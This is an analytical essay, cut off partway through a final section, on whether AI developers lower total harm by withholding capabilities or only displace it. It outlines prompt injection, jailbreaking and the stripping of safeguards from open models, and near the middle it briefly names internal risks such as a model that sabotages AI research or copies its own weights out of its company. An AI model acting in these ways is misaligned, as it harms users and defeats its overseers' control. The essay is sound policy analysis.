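# Withholding AI capabilities as a safety measure, and whether the risk moves elsewhere

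## What it means to withhold a capability, and where the risk could go

An AI developer withholds a capability when it chooses not to offer an ability that its model has, or that it could build. It may keep the ability from everyone or from all but vetted users. The ability can be a skill, such as finding flaws in software, or a whole modality (a type of input or output, such as voice or video). Sometimes the developer withholds an entire model, as OpenAI did for most of 2019 with the largest version of its text generator GPT-2. The usual reason is that someone would use the ability to do harm. It is harder to establish whether withholding the ability prevents that harm, because the people who wanted it can still look for it elsewhere, and other developers may offer it.

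In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that can closely imitate a person's voice using only text and a 15-second recording. OpenAI had built it in late 2022 and already used it for ChatGPT's preset voices, but let only a small group of partners try the cloning. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) explains that OpenAI decided against a wide release because of the risk of misuse, especially in an election year. In March 2025 the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports examined cloning products from six other companies. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of them did not take basic steps to stop customers from cloning a voice without consent. A fraudster who wanted to impersonate someone's grandson on the phone could therefore turn to another company's product. OpenAI's decision kept Voice Engine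 out of that fraud, but may or may not have prevented any of the calls.

### The forms of withholding, and who can reverse them

The most fundamental way to withhold a capability is to leave the relevant material out of the training data. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. The company filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training set so that the model would be bad at making them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review from February of that year, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), says it seems to work better on complex tasks, such as helping to develop a weapon, than on simple ones, such as writing offensive text. A developer can hardly leave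 out some skills, such as coding, which is among the most valuable things a model does but is also the basis of hacking. To restore a capability that was left out, the developer has to train the model again. An outsider needs both the missing material and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does.

A developer can instead train a model as usual and try to remove the ability afterwards. "Unlearning" methods adjust a finished model so that it loses, for example, its knowledge of biological threats. In distillation, a smaller model learns by imitating a larger one. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders a head start, considers both as ways to give defenders a narrow security tool instead of the general model. Researchers have so far struggled to stop people who have the weights from undoing unlearning by retraining the model on harmful examples.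 The developer can also go back to the original model if it has kept a copy.

Voice Engine is an example of withholding one level further out, where the developer leaves the ability intact but does not release the modality or tool. Only the developer can reverse this decision, and it can do so overnight. Users of a closed service cannot get around the restriction because none of their requests reach the missing function.

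In a restricted release, the developer gives a model, or some of its abilities, only to vetted users. It may check customers' identities or screen them against lists of known scammers. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Mythos, a model strong in cybersecurity, and OpenAI now does it with cloned voices. Any customer of OpenAI's programming interface can create a voice from a written description, but only "eligible customers" can create one from a recording, and they must also upload a second recording of the speaker reading a fixed sentence of consent. The developer can widen or close the list of vetted users at will. The restriction can fail if a vetted customer shares access or turns out to be untrustworthy.

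The shallowest form of withholding is refusal. The developer trains the model to decline a class of requests, or filters its inputs and outputs. *Asymmetry by Design* points out that neither measure changes what the model is able to do. Any user who finds the right wording can therefore get around a refusal, at least for a while. This is called jailbreaking, and one crowd-sourced effort cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* collected over 60,000 successful examples. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were even easier to get around, because users had the program on their own machines and could delete the few lines of code that ran the safety filter. Filters also block harmless requests. DALL-E 2, for example, once rejected a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

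A restriction can be shallow in this ordering and still be strong. Leaving a button out of a closed product is a shallow change, but it is about the hardest one for a user to undo. Once the weights are public, leaving out the button no longer helps, because anyone can write their own interface, and a little retraining removes refusals. Gaps in the training data hold up best. According to the 2026 report, data filtering prevents harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences that developers add after training.

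### Attacks on the user and misuse by the user

Developers switch functions off for two different purposes, and evidence about one often turns up in arguments about the other.

One purpose of withholding a capability is to protect the user from a third party. In a typical attack, called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, the user's AI assistant reads it during an ordinary task, and the model acts on the planted text as if the user had typed it. If the assistant can also reach the internet, it may send the user's private data to the attacker. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that OpenAI introduced in February 2026 to counter this. Lockdown Mode turns off or limits live browsing, file downloads, agent mode and several other connections. Browsing uses stored copies of pages, so no live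 request leaves OpenAI's network and data can't escape that way. Planted instructions can still reach the model and spoil an answer, as OpenAI acknowledges on its help page, but the setting blocks the last step of the theft, which is sending the data to the attacker. This reduces what security engineers call the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can send data to a system, take data from it or make it act.

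This kind of protection depends little on what rival companies offer, because an attacker who wants one person's files cannot make that person switch to an assistant with weaker protections. The person might switch anyway out of annoyance at the lost features, and the attacker might pick another victim, but a user who stays is still safer.

In cases of misuse, the user causes the harm. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. The victim, such as a grandmother who receives a scam call, may never have used the product. The person the restriction is meant to stop can choose another provider, and has more reason to switch than most customers. The restriction therefore reduces misuse only to the extent that the alternatives are worse for that person's purpose.

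The US standards body NIST (2025) makes much the same distinction in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It separates direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's primary user, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker controls a resource that the system reads. The two distinctions match only loosely, since a user can also attack the company that runs the service, but the attacker's position is what to look for.

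*AI safety is not a model property*, an essay co-written by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, uses phishing to illustrate a further difficulty with misuse. A phishing email is an ordinary email that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The malice is in the page behind the link, which the model never sees. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. The essay allows for exceptions where the content is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. In other cases, the developer must either withhold the ability from everyone or find out who the customer is.

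Withholding a single capability can both protect users and hinder misuse. Cutting an assistant off from the live web protects an accountant from instructions injected into web pages, and it also inconveniences a swindler who is researching targets. The accountant stays protected, but the swindler can do the research in a browser instead.

### Where the risk can go

Displacement occurs when a restriction prevents harm in one place and the harm then happens elsewhere, by another route or at another time. Most obviously, it can move to another provider. Substitution means switching from a restricted product to another that does the same job. It need not involve any harm, since an audiobook producer who cannot get a cloned voice from OpenAI and uses another company's tool is also substituting. Circumvention means staying with the restricted product and getting round the restriction, for instance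 by jailbreaking. A developer can fight circumvention with better engineering, but it can do nothing about substitution on its own. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Companies also disagree about what is dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly.

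A second destination is the open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which nobody can recall. A misuser who moves to one escapes every safeguard that depends on a company, such as suspending accounts or giving logs to the police, so the restriction can make matters worse than they were before. How long the misuser must wait for an open model with the withheld capability depends on the lag between closed and open models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put at less than a year and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) at several months. Still, many people lack the skill or motive to strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and hosting sites can deter casual users by taking dangerous models down. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question how much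 risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

The misuser may also fall back on a method that doesn't use AI. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) observes that the "granny scam" is older than voice cloning, though a fraud specialist told the outlet that the pace and the believability of the voices had changed. Forgers had Photoshop before they had image generators. Much of the literature therefore argues in terms of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. A known weakness of this measure is that each of a series of releases can add an acceptably small amount of risk while the total becomes large.

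Harm can also move to a later date. The policy researcher Helen Toner explains the mechanism in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, is a fixed level, so it gets cheaper to reach every month. Toner calls the delay an "adaptation buffer". The term used here is preparation window, the time between a capability's first appearance in a restricted model and its appearance in one that anyone can use without safeguards. Its value depends on what defenders can finish in that time. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, suggest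 that a few weeks might have been enough for companies to patch their software, while vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer.

Finally, risk can remain inside the developer, which keeps the capability it withholds from the public. OpenAI continued to use Voice Engine in its own products after deciding not to sell voice cloning, which seems fairly harmless for a voice model. For stronger systems, Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that rules about deployment miss some of the most serious future risks, which may come from companies' use of their own models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists several such risks, including a model that sabotages AI research or copies its own weights out of the company. Thieves could also steal the weights and use a frontier model without a provider monitoring them, although no such theft had been publicly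 confirmed as of December 2025.

Displacement may be only partial. Anderljung and Hazell argue that even if some determined people train their own model to design toxins, it is worth having fewer people able to design them with software. A restriction can even reduce harm from products it doesn't cover, for instance because some would-be offenders overestimate its reach and give up altogether. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits.

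### Why blocked requests are a poor measure

Developers can count the requests they block, but the quantity that matters is aggregate harm, the total across all providers and routes. The same number of blocked requests can prevent very different amounts of harm. Suppose a voice service logs 1,000 blocked cloning requests in a month, 900 from people with innocent projects and 100 from fraudsters who each plan one call. The block prevents five fraudulent calls if 95 of the fraudsters go to a competitor and the rest give up, but 95 calls if only five go to a competitor.

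The log also misses harmful requests that got through, because a successful jailbreak looks like normal traffic, and so does a harmful task split into innocuous pieces. If a developer never ships the function, as with Voice Engine, nobody can request it, so the count stays at zero no matter how much harm the decision prevents.

Anderljung and Hazell offer a more careful way to judge a restriction, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It is the product of two ratios:

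- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

A higher product makes a stronger case for the restriction. Displacement lowers the "average effect on misuses". A developer that relies on its own log will tend to set this at 100 per cent, because the blocked requests produced nothing. If 95 of the 100 fraudsters made their calls with another tool, the true figure is 5 per cent and the case is twenty times weaker. But innocent customers also find other tools, which reduces the harm of blocking them. If both groups substitute at the same rate, the ratio does not change, so a restriction can score well on it while having almost no effect on either group.

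So we have to ask whether aggregate harm is lower than it would have been if the developer had offered the capability, and if so, by how much and for how long.

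## When one developer's restriction lowers total harm in theory

A restriction lowers total harm if the people it stops do less damage afterwards than they would have done with the restricted product. The formula below expresses this condition. It is a simple illustration that does not come from the published literature, but many of the disagreements in that literature are about one of its terms.

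### A formula for displaced harm

For one type of harm, such as fraud with cloned voices, let:

- s = the developer's share of the total harm, meaning the part that passes through its product
- b = the fraction of that harm that the restriction stops at the product
- d = the fraction of the stopped uses that move elsewhere
- r = the harm of a moved use, relative to the harm it would have done before

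Change in total harm = −s × b × (1 − d × r)

The restriction removes s × b of harm, and the uses that move elsewhere add back s × b × d × r. Total harm therefore rises when d × r is greater than 1.

Suppose 30% of all cloned-voice fraud passes through one company's product (s = 0.3). The company withdraws cloning completely (b = 1), and 80% of the fraudsters find another tool (d = 0.8). If the other tool is clumsy and each fraud that moves to it does half as much harm (r = 0.5), total harm falls by 0.3 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5), or 18%. If each one does one and a half times as much harm (r = 1.5), total harm rises by 6%.

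Since d cannot exceed 1, displacement alone never increases total harm. Even if every fraudster moves, harm rises only if they do more damage in the new place. "They will just go elsewhere" is therefore an argument that a restriction is useless, but someone who claims it is harmful also needs a reason to think r is above 1.

Weaker, more expensive or harder-to-use tools push r down. A fraudster who has to pay more, learn a new program or buy hardware will probably make fewer and less convincing calls. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But they point out that one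 skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Once that happens, the difficulty of retraining the model no longer keeps r low.

The loss of monitoring and reporting raises r. A company that hosts a model can review hundreds of requests from one account, which tells it far more about a customer's purpose than any single request. A fraudster who moves to an open-weight model avoids this scrutiny and can also remove any watermark that would have identified the audio as artificial. The rise in r depends on how good the original monitoring was, and is very small if the service barely watched its customers. According to *AI safety is not a model property*, developers have published too little for outsiders to judge how good their monitoring is.

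The size of d depends on what misusers know and how hard it is for them to switch models. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the reverse decision, in which a company drops a safeguard because a rival's equally capable model lacks it. They conclude that total misuse would stay the same only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from having both. They doubt that these conditions usually hold. An attacker may choose a model because it is famous, without knowing that a more obscure one would be more helpful. Moving from a hosted service to an open-weight model can be a lot of work. Misusers can also combine several models, so a second permissive model may help them even when the first is already available. These are all reasons to expect that a restriction at one company does some good.

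The formula uses averages, which mislead if the most harmful users are also the most persistent. Suppose 20 of 100 blocked users caused 80% of the harm, and all 20 move elsewhere while the other 80 give up. Counting users gives d = 0.2. If r is assumed to be 1, the formula gives an 80% reduction in the harm that went through the product, but the actual reduction is 20%. The formula also leaves out the value honest users lose and assumes other developers don't change their behavior.

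### Withholding when everyone eventually moves

The formula compares two situations at a single moment. Withholding can also lower total harm when every misuser eventually gets an equivalent tool, provided that defenders use the delay to prepare.

Suppose attackers with a new hacking ability cause 10 units of harm a month while software is unpatched and 2 units a month afterwards, and that defenders need six months with the same ability to patch the software. If the developer releases the ability to everyone at once, attackers cause 72 units of harm in their first year (six months at 10 and six at 2). If the developer gives it only to defenders and attackers find an equivalent six months later, attackers cause 24 units in their first year with it. If they find it after four months, they cause 40. In both restricted cases every attacker switches to the equivalent, so d is 1, but r falls to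 a third or a little over half because more of the attacks meet patched software.

If the defenders do nothing in those six months, the attackers' first year still causes 72 units of harm, only later. The same happens if the developer also withholds the ability from defenders and they cannot prepare without it. A delay still helps the people it spares for half a year, but it doesn't lastingly reduce harm.

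Part of Tse and colleagues' test for releasing open-weight models is whether defences can adapt faster than open models improve and attackers gain access to them. The same model may therefore be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable the next. Their example of a staged release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Citing the model's potential for misuse, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights last. Even a developer that intends to publish a model's weights can give defenders time to prepare, although how much time depends on how long a rival takes to catch up.

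### When the least careful developer decides

Economists have a general theory for cases where protection depends on several parties. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) asked how much of a public good people supply voluntarily under different rules for combining their contributions. Economists usually assume that the total is the sum of the contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets only as much as the largest provides, as when many people look for a cure and one success is enough.

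In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian applied these rules to computer security. In his model, each party chooses an effort x, pays a cost c per unit of effort, and receives a value v if the system works. The probability P that the system works depends on the combined effort F, so each party tries to maximise P(F) × v − c × x. Under the weakest-link rule, F is the smaller of two efforts. Exceeding the other party's effort achieves nothing, so each party matches it only up to the point where another unit would cost more than it gains. The best outcome they can reach without coordination is therefore the effort level that suits the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Worse outcomes are also stable, including the one in which nobody makes any effort, because one party's effort alone would achieve nothing.

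Withholding fits the weakest-link rule when misusers have a perfect substitute, so that d × r equals 1. A developer that restricts more than its least careful rival then doesn't change total harm. If blocked users don't move to another model, d × r is 0 and restrictions add up, because each developer removes its own share of the harm. Most real cases presumably lie in between. Defensive work can be closer to best-shot. If one developer uses a restricted model to find a software flaw and the software's maker fixes it, everyone who installs the fix is safer, whatever other developers do.

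Hirshleifer found that voluntary provision is less of a problem under the weakest-link rule than under simple addition, because nobody can leave the work to others when every link counts. In Varian's version with identical parties, each one chooses the socially best level of effort. But when the parties are unequal, the one with the highest costs sets the level for all, and a larger group is likely to include someone with even higher costs. This bodes poorly for withholding, because AI developers differ greatly in what they would lose by it and their number keeps growing.

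Varian's model assumes that every party values the system's success and knows the others' costs and benefits. A developer that bears little of the loss when a stranger is defrauded places a low value, v, on success and will do little unless someone changes its incentives. For the weakest-link case, Varian proposes a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of due care and makes those who fall short pay for the damage, so meeting the standard is each party's best choice as long as the others do too. Making everyone pay for any failure, however careful they were, does not work in general. For AI, this favours a common standard over one company's restraint.

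His short section on adversaries gives more reason to think partial obstacles help. There the chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If effort costs the attacker more, relative to the prize, than it costs the defender, the attacker gives up, and the defender needs only enough effort to deter him. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps trying. Raising the cost of misuse can therefore move a case from the second outcome to the first. This would probably work on someone who makes fake nudes of a classmate out of boredom, but much less on a gang that hopes to steal millions.

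In these models the careless party has different interests from the rest. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), showed that a similar problem arises among people who all want the same thing. Several well-meaning actors can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each makes an imperfect estimate of whether the step would do more good than harm, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic actor therefore decides for everyone, and with more actors, it is more likely that one of them is badly wrong.

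Suppose releasing a certain model would be harmful and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. If one of the original five commits to withholding the model regardless of its own estimate, the chance falls from 41% to 34%. That reduction of about seven percentage points is worthwhile, but most of the risk remains.

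These figures assume that the developers make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same flawed safety test, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance of a release is closer to 10%. The curse is also weaker for actions that an actor can reverse, so it applies more to publishing weights than to enabling a feature in a hosted product. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position become less willing to act alone, for example by pooling their evidence first or deferring to the group's judgement. But when the group is too cautious, the principle also holds back the one actor who has correctly seen that a release would do good.

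### Visible and hidden precautions

A householder's new lock may simply send the burglar next door, just as withholding an AI capability may simply move the risk elsewhere. Economists have studied this problem in burglary since at least *Private security and the public safety* (Clotfelter, 1978). *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) compared individuals' motive to protect their own property with that of society as a whole. The motives differ because moving a burglary next door benefits the householder but not society.

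A developer can be in the householder's position. If it mainly wants to keep its name out of the news, it benefits from the full s × b, the harm that no longer passes through its product, while total harm falls by only s × b × (1 − d × r). The developer may therefore withhold a capability even when doing so doesn't reduce total harm, and may sincerely call the result a success.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, distinguished precautions that a criminal can see from those he can't. Barbed wire and deadbolts may shift crime to people without them. A hidden precaution can protect everyone, because the criminal doesn't know whom to avoid. They studied LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets the police find a stolen car. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has one, so an owner who installs it is no less likely than other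 owners to have the car stolen. Any fall in thefts benefits car owners in general.

Car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after LoJack arrived, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary of Ayres and Levitt's study. These are changes over time, so other causes may explain part of the declines. The study found no appreciable change in other crimes, which is evidence against both a general fall in crime and car thieves switching to other crimes. Ayres and Levitt also estimated that buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. People will therefore buy too few of these devices, whereas they may well buy too many deadbolts.

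Removing a function is like fitting a deadbolt, because a fraudster sees at once that the product doesn't clone voices and looks for one that does. Quiet monitoring is more like LoJack, the hidden tracker for stolen cars. If some providers report fraud to the police and customers can't tell which, a fraudster runs a risk at all of them, and some fraudsters may give up. Companies that do no monitoring would then benefit too, an effect known as diffusion of benefits. The analogy fails when a fraudster can find a product he knows is unmonitored, such as an open-weight model on his own machine. Hidden monitoring can therefore deter only people who find such a model too weak or too much trouble to use. It also requires the developer to keep offering the capability, so some harm occurs before anyone notices. That would make it a poor choice for a capability that could kill thousands of people in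 a single use.

### Marginal risk

Anyone who asks what a restriction achieves is also asking what a release would add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave the AI debate its standard method for answering this. The 25 authors applied the idea of marginal risk to open-weight models, which they compared with closed models and with older technologies such as web search. They borrowed from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of spelling out who might attack and how. Their framework has six steps:

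1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond this.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Some, for instance, showed that a model could produce dangerous information but not whether a search engine could too. The studies had not measured how much danger the models added, but that doesn't prove the danger was small.

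They then worked through two cases of their own. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully. That judgement, from February 2024, explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not change the balance between attackers and defenders. Two years later, Anthropic considered a model's hacking skills reason enough to restrict it to vetted users, so the conclusion needs to be reassessed even if the method is sound.

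Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, and a Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 of them with simpler techniques. But users could retrain an open image model to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared the retrained version, people with no skill could run it on an ordinary laptop. The researchers concluded that stopping the spread of these models was generally no longer feasible, although platforms could still act against versions made for this purpose and against the images themselves.

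In this second case, the first capable open image model added a great deal of risk, but another of the same quality would add much less because the first is still available. Withholding the later model therefore prevents little harm, and a developer who releases it can truthfully cite this as a reason.

The framework was not meant to settle decisions on its own. Kapoor and colleagues note that it provides no way to weigh the added risk of a release against its benefits, or to count what society loses when a developer does not release a model. It also can't deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet. Tse and colleagues have since turned the idea into a scale of precautions. It calls for the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for open-weight models that surpass the best closed models, standardised tests for those that equal them, and lighter measures for those well below them.

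A closed model comes with monitoring and refusals that its users cannot simply delete, so misusers may not be able to use all of its capabilities. An open model with the same capabilities makes all of them available. Tse and colleagues recognise this elsewhere in the same document, where they recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. An open release therefore has to be compared with what misusers can actually obtain, and the fact that it matches the closed frontier is no evidence that it adds little.

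### The creeping baseline

The main objection to marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline, so many small additions can become a large total. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the growth could be exponential. For example, if 20 successive releases each raise the risk by 5%, the total will be about 2.65 times the original level.

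*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes two baselines that developers' safety policies often blur. A "pre-AI" baseline is the world without modern AI systems, for example with the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available, so only this baseline rises as riskier models are released.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, released in August 2025, shows how such a comparison works. OpenAI retrained the model for malicious tasks, found that it was not substantially more dangerous than other existing models, open or closed, and then published the weights. Other people have since produced hundreds of versions with the refusals removed. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that the standard is "a moving target", and OpenAI was one of the companies moving it. According to AI Frontiers'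 *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was behind the best closed models, including its own GPT-5, which came out two days later.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which standards could erode when companies measure themselves against competitors. In a race to the bottom, one developer drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow to keep up. In the slower version, which they compare to a frog in gradually heated water, many decisions each add a little risk and nobody tracks the total. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut back on safety because a competitor has had more fatal crashes.

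The forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes the moral version of this objection. If a careless laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the existence of a second careless laboratory doesn't excuse the first. The post adds that a developer can stay under any limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies that each add 1% a month together add about 10%.

A commenter replied with an example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed determines the outcome, and any such system has a 10% chance of being safe. The risk of catastrophe is 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds only 2.9 points, far less than a third of the total. The author conceded that the post had overestimated marginal risk where several developers could each cause the same disaster.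 The objection has force because each developer in the example could correctly say that its own withdrawal would hardly help, even though a joint withdrawal would remove the whole risk.

Defenders of the moving baseline reply that a fixed one can require pointless sacrifices. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, accepts that comparisons with current models may allow "risk creep". It adds that a fixed historical standard could handicap a developer whose competitors take fewer precautions. If a capability is already freely available, withholding it may considerably disadvantage honest users without hindering misusers. In August 2025, AI Frontiers went further, arguing that restrictions need strong evidence of harm and that such evidence was lacking.

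Whether one developer's restriction lowers harm depends on what else is available, so it must be judged against the present world. Judging whether total harm is tolerable requires a fixed baseline, and no single company can do much to change that total. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce aggregate risk before it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether a series of individually acceptable releases has changed what is safe to release next, but neither proposal gives anyone the power to stop such a series.

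The formula leaves out the effect of one release on the next. If developers judge their releases against what is already available, each release makes the next one easier to justify. A developer that withholds a model may prevent harm beyond what its own product would cause, because the next developer can't cite that model to justify a release. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and it vanishes as soon as another developer releases an equivalent.

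### Whether defences belong downstream

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the marginal risk framework, go further in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Their examples include phishing emails, where the model never sees what makes the email malicious, and biological weapons, where most of the steps look like ordinary biology. A propagandist could use even a model that refused to write anything false, by having it summarise true stories and adding the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did.

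A downstream defence is useful because its effect doesn't depend on d in the formula. An email filter that catches a phishing message works whether the sender used a restricted model, an open one or no AI at all. The fraudster therefore gains nothing by changing providers, which is the form of displacement that most undermines withholding. Harm can still be displaced in other ways, since he may look for a victim with a worse filter or phone instead.

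The argument is strong only where a good downstream defence exists. It is strong for phishing, because email scanners and lists of malicious links have improved over decades. Phone calls that use cloned voices pass through no comparable filter. For biological weapons, suppliers of materials and synthetic DNA can screen their customers, which may stop more attackers than a model's refusals would. Software makers can fix flaws, but they need time, and withholding may be the only way to give it to them. Platforms can remove the non-consensual sexual images they find, but people also share such images in encrypted chats, and victims suffer much of the harm before a platform acts.

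Even when a model lacks the context to tell harmful requests from honest ones, withholding an ability from everyone can make sense if the honest uses are worth less than the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed non-consensual nudes as an exception to their rule, then corrected themselves because a model cannot determine whether the person in the picture has consented. They still think refusing to produce any nudes is worth the loss of honest uses, though refusing to write any emails would be absurd.

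Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that downstream defences place a large burden on the rest of society, which has to learn, for example, that a realistic video proves nothing, while the developer keeps the profits from the model. They think developers have a moral duty to bear part of this burden but see no legal way to make them do so. A developer that withholds a capability bears some of the burden itself, through lost sales, and passes some on to its honest customers.

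Downstream defenders also need early warning of dangerous abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor want the experts who test models for these abilities to concentrate on providing that warning, so that others can build defences in time. They want independent testers to lead the work because they doubt that developers will do it well by themselves. A company that proves its model can carry out a serious attack, and cannot prevent it, would have to admit this when it releases the model. If the developer delays the release while the testers give warning and the defenders prepare, withholding and downstream defence support each other, and the benefit lasts after the withheld ability has become available everywhere.

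## What security engineering shows about removing functions

Engineers removed functions from software to protect its users long before anyone withheld an AI model, and they have measured some of the results.

### Least privilege and the attack surface

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out design principles that security engineers still use. The best known is least privilege, which holds that a program or user should have only the permissions needed for the job. For example, a program that prints invoices shouldn't be able to delete the customer database, so that neither a bug nor an attacker who takes over the program can make it do so. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless somebody has granted it.

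Engineers can use least privilege to decide what to take away, but not to measure how much safer the system becomes. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing two versions of a system by counting the opportunities each gives an attacker. They left out known bugs because a system with few reported bugs may still be highly exposed to attack. Their count had three dimensions: the things an attacker wants to control or can use to get that control, the channels that lead to them, and the access rights that protect them.

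Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing later made the measure more exact. They listed a system's entry points, where data comes in, and its exit points, where data goes out. They added its channels, such as network connections, and its untrusted data items, such as files that both the system and an attacker can reach. Each of these resources adds to the attack surface according to a ratio:

Contribution = damage potential ÷ effort the attacker needs

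A function's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort of attacking through it depends on the access rights an attacker must first obtain. Manadhata and Wing added up functions, channels and data separately, so the result is three numbers.

Suppose a small company's website has a search page, a page where anyone can upload files, and a settings page for administrators. The scores in this example are invented.

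| Resource | Type | Damage potential | Effort | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | Function | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Upload page | Function | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Settings page | Function | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Web connection | Channel | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Uploaded files | Data | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Settings file | Data | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The attack surface is 8 for functions, 4 for channels and 4 for data. If the company removes the upload page and the files that came through it, the figure for functions falls to 3 and the figure for data to 1. The figure for channels stays at 4 because the search page still needs the web connection. Removing the settings page instead would lower the figure for functions only to 7, because although that page is just as powerful as the upload page, an attacker needs an administrator's password to reach it.

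The scores are a matter of judgement, and the measure describes opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks. Mobility Engineering Technology's summary of this work, *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System*, reports a formal proof that a larger attack surface gives the same attacker more potential attacks. The proof doesn't cover what the attacker does when he finds the upload page gone. He might give up, attack the search page, or look for another company to attack.

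### How many flaws disappear with the code

In *Less is More*, Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis (2019) measured how removing unused code from web applications affects known security flaws. They studied four popular applications: the database tool phpMyAdmin, the wiki software MediaWiki, the online-shop software Magento and the blogging software WordPress. They selected 69 of the most severe flaws reported since 2013 and traced each to the lines of code responsible.

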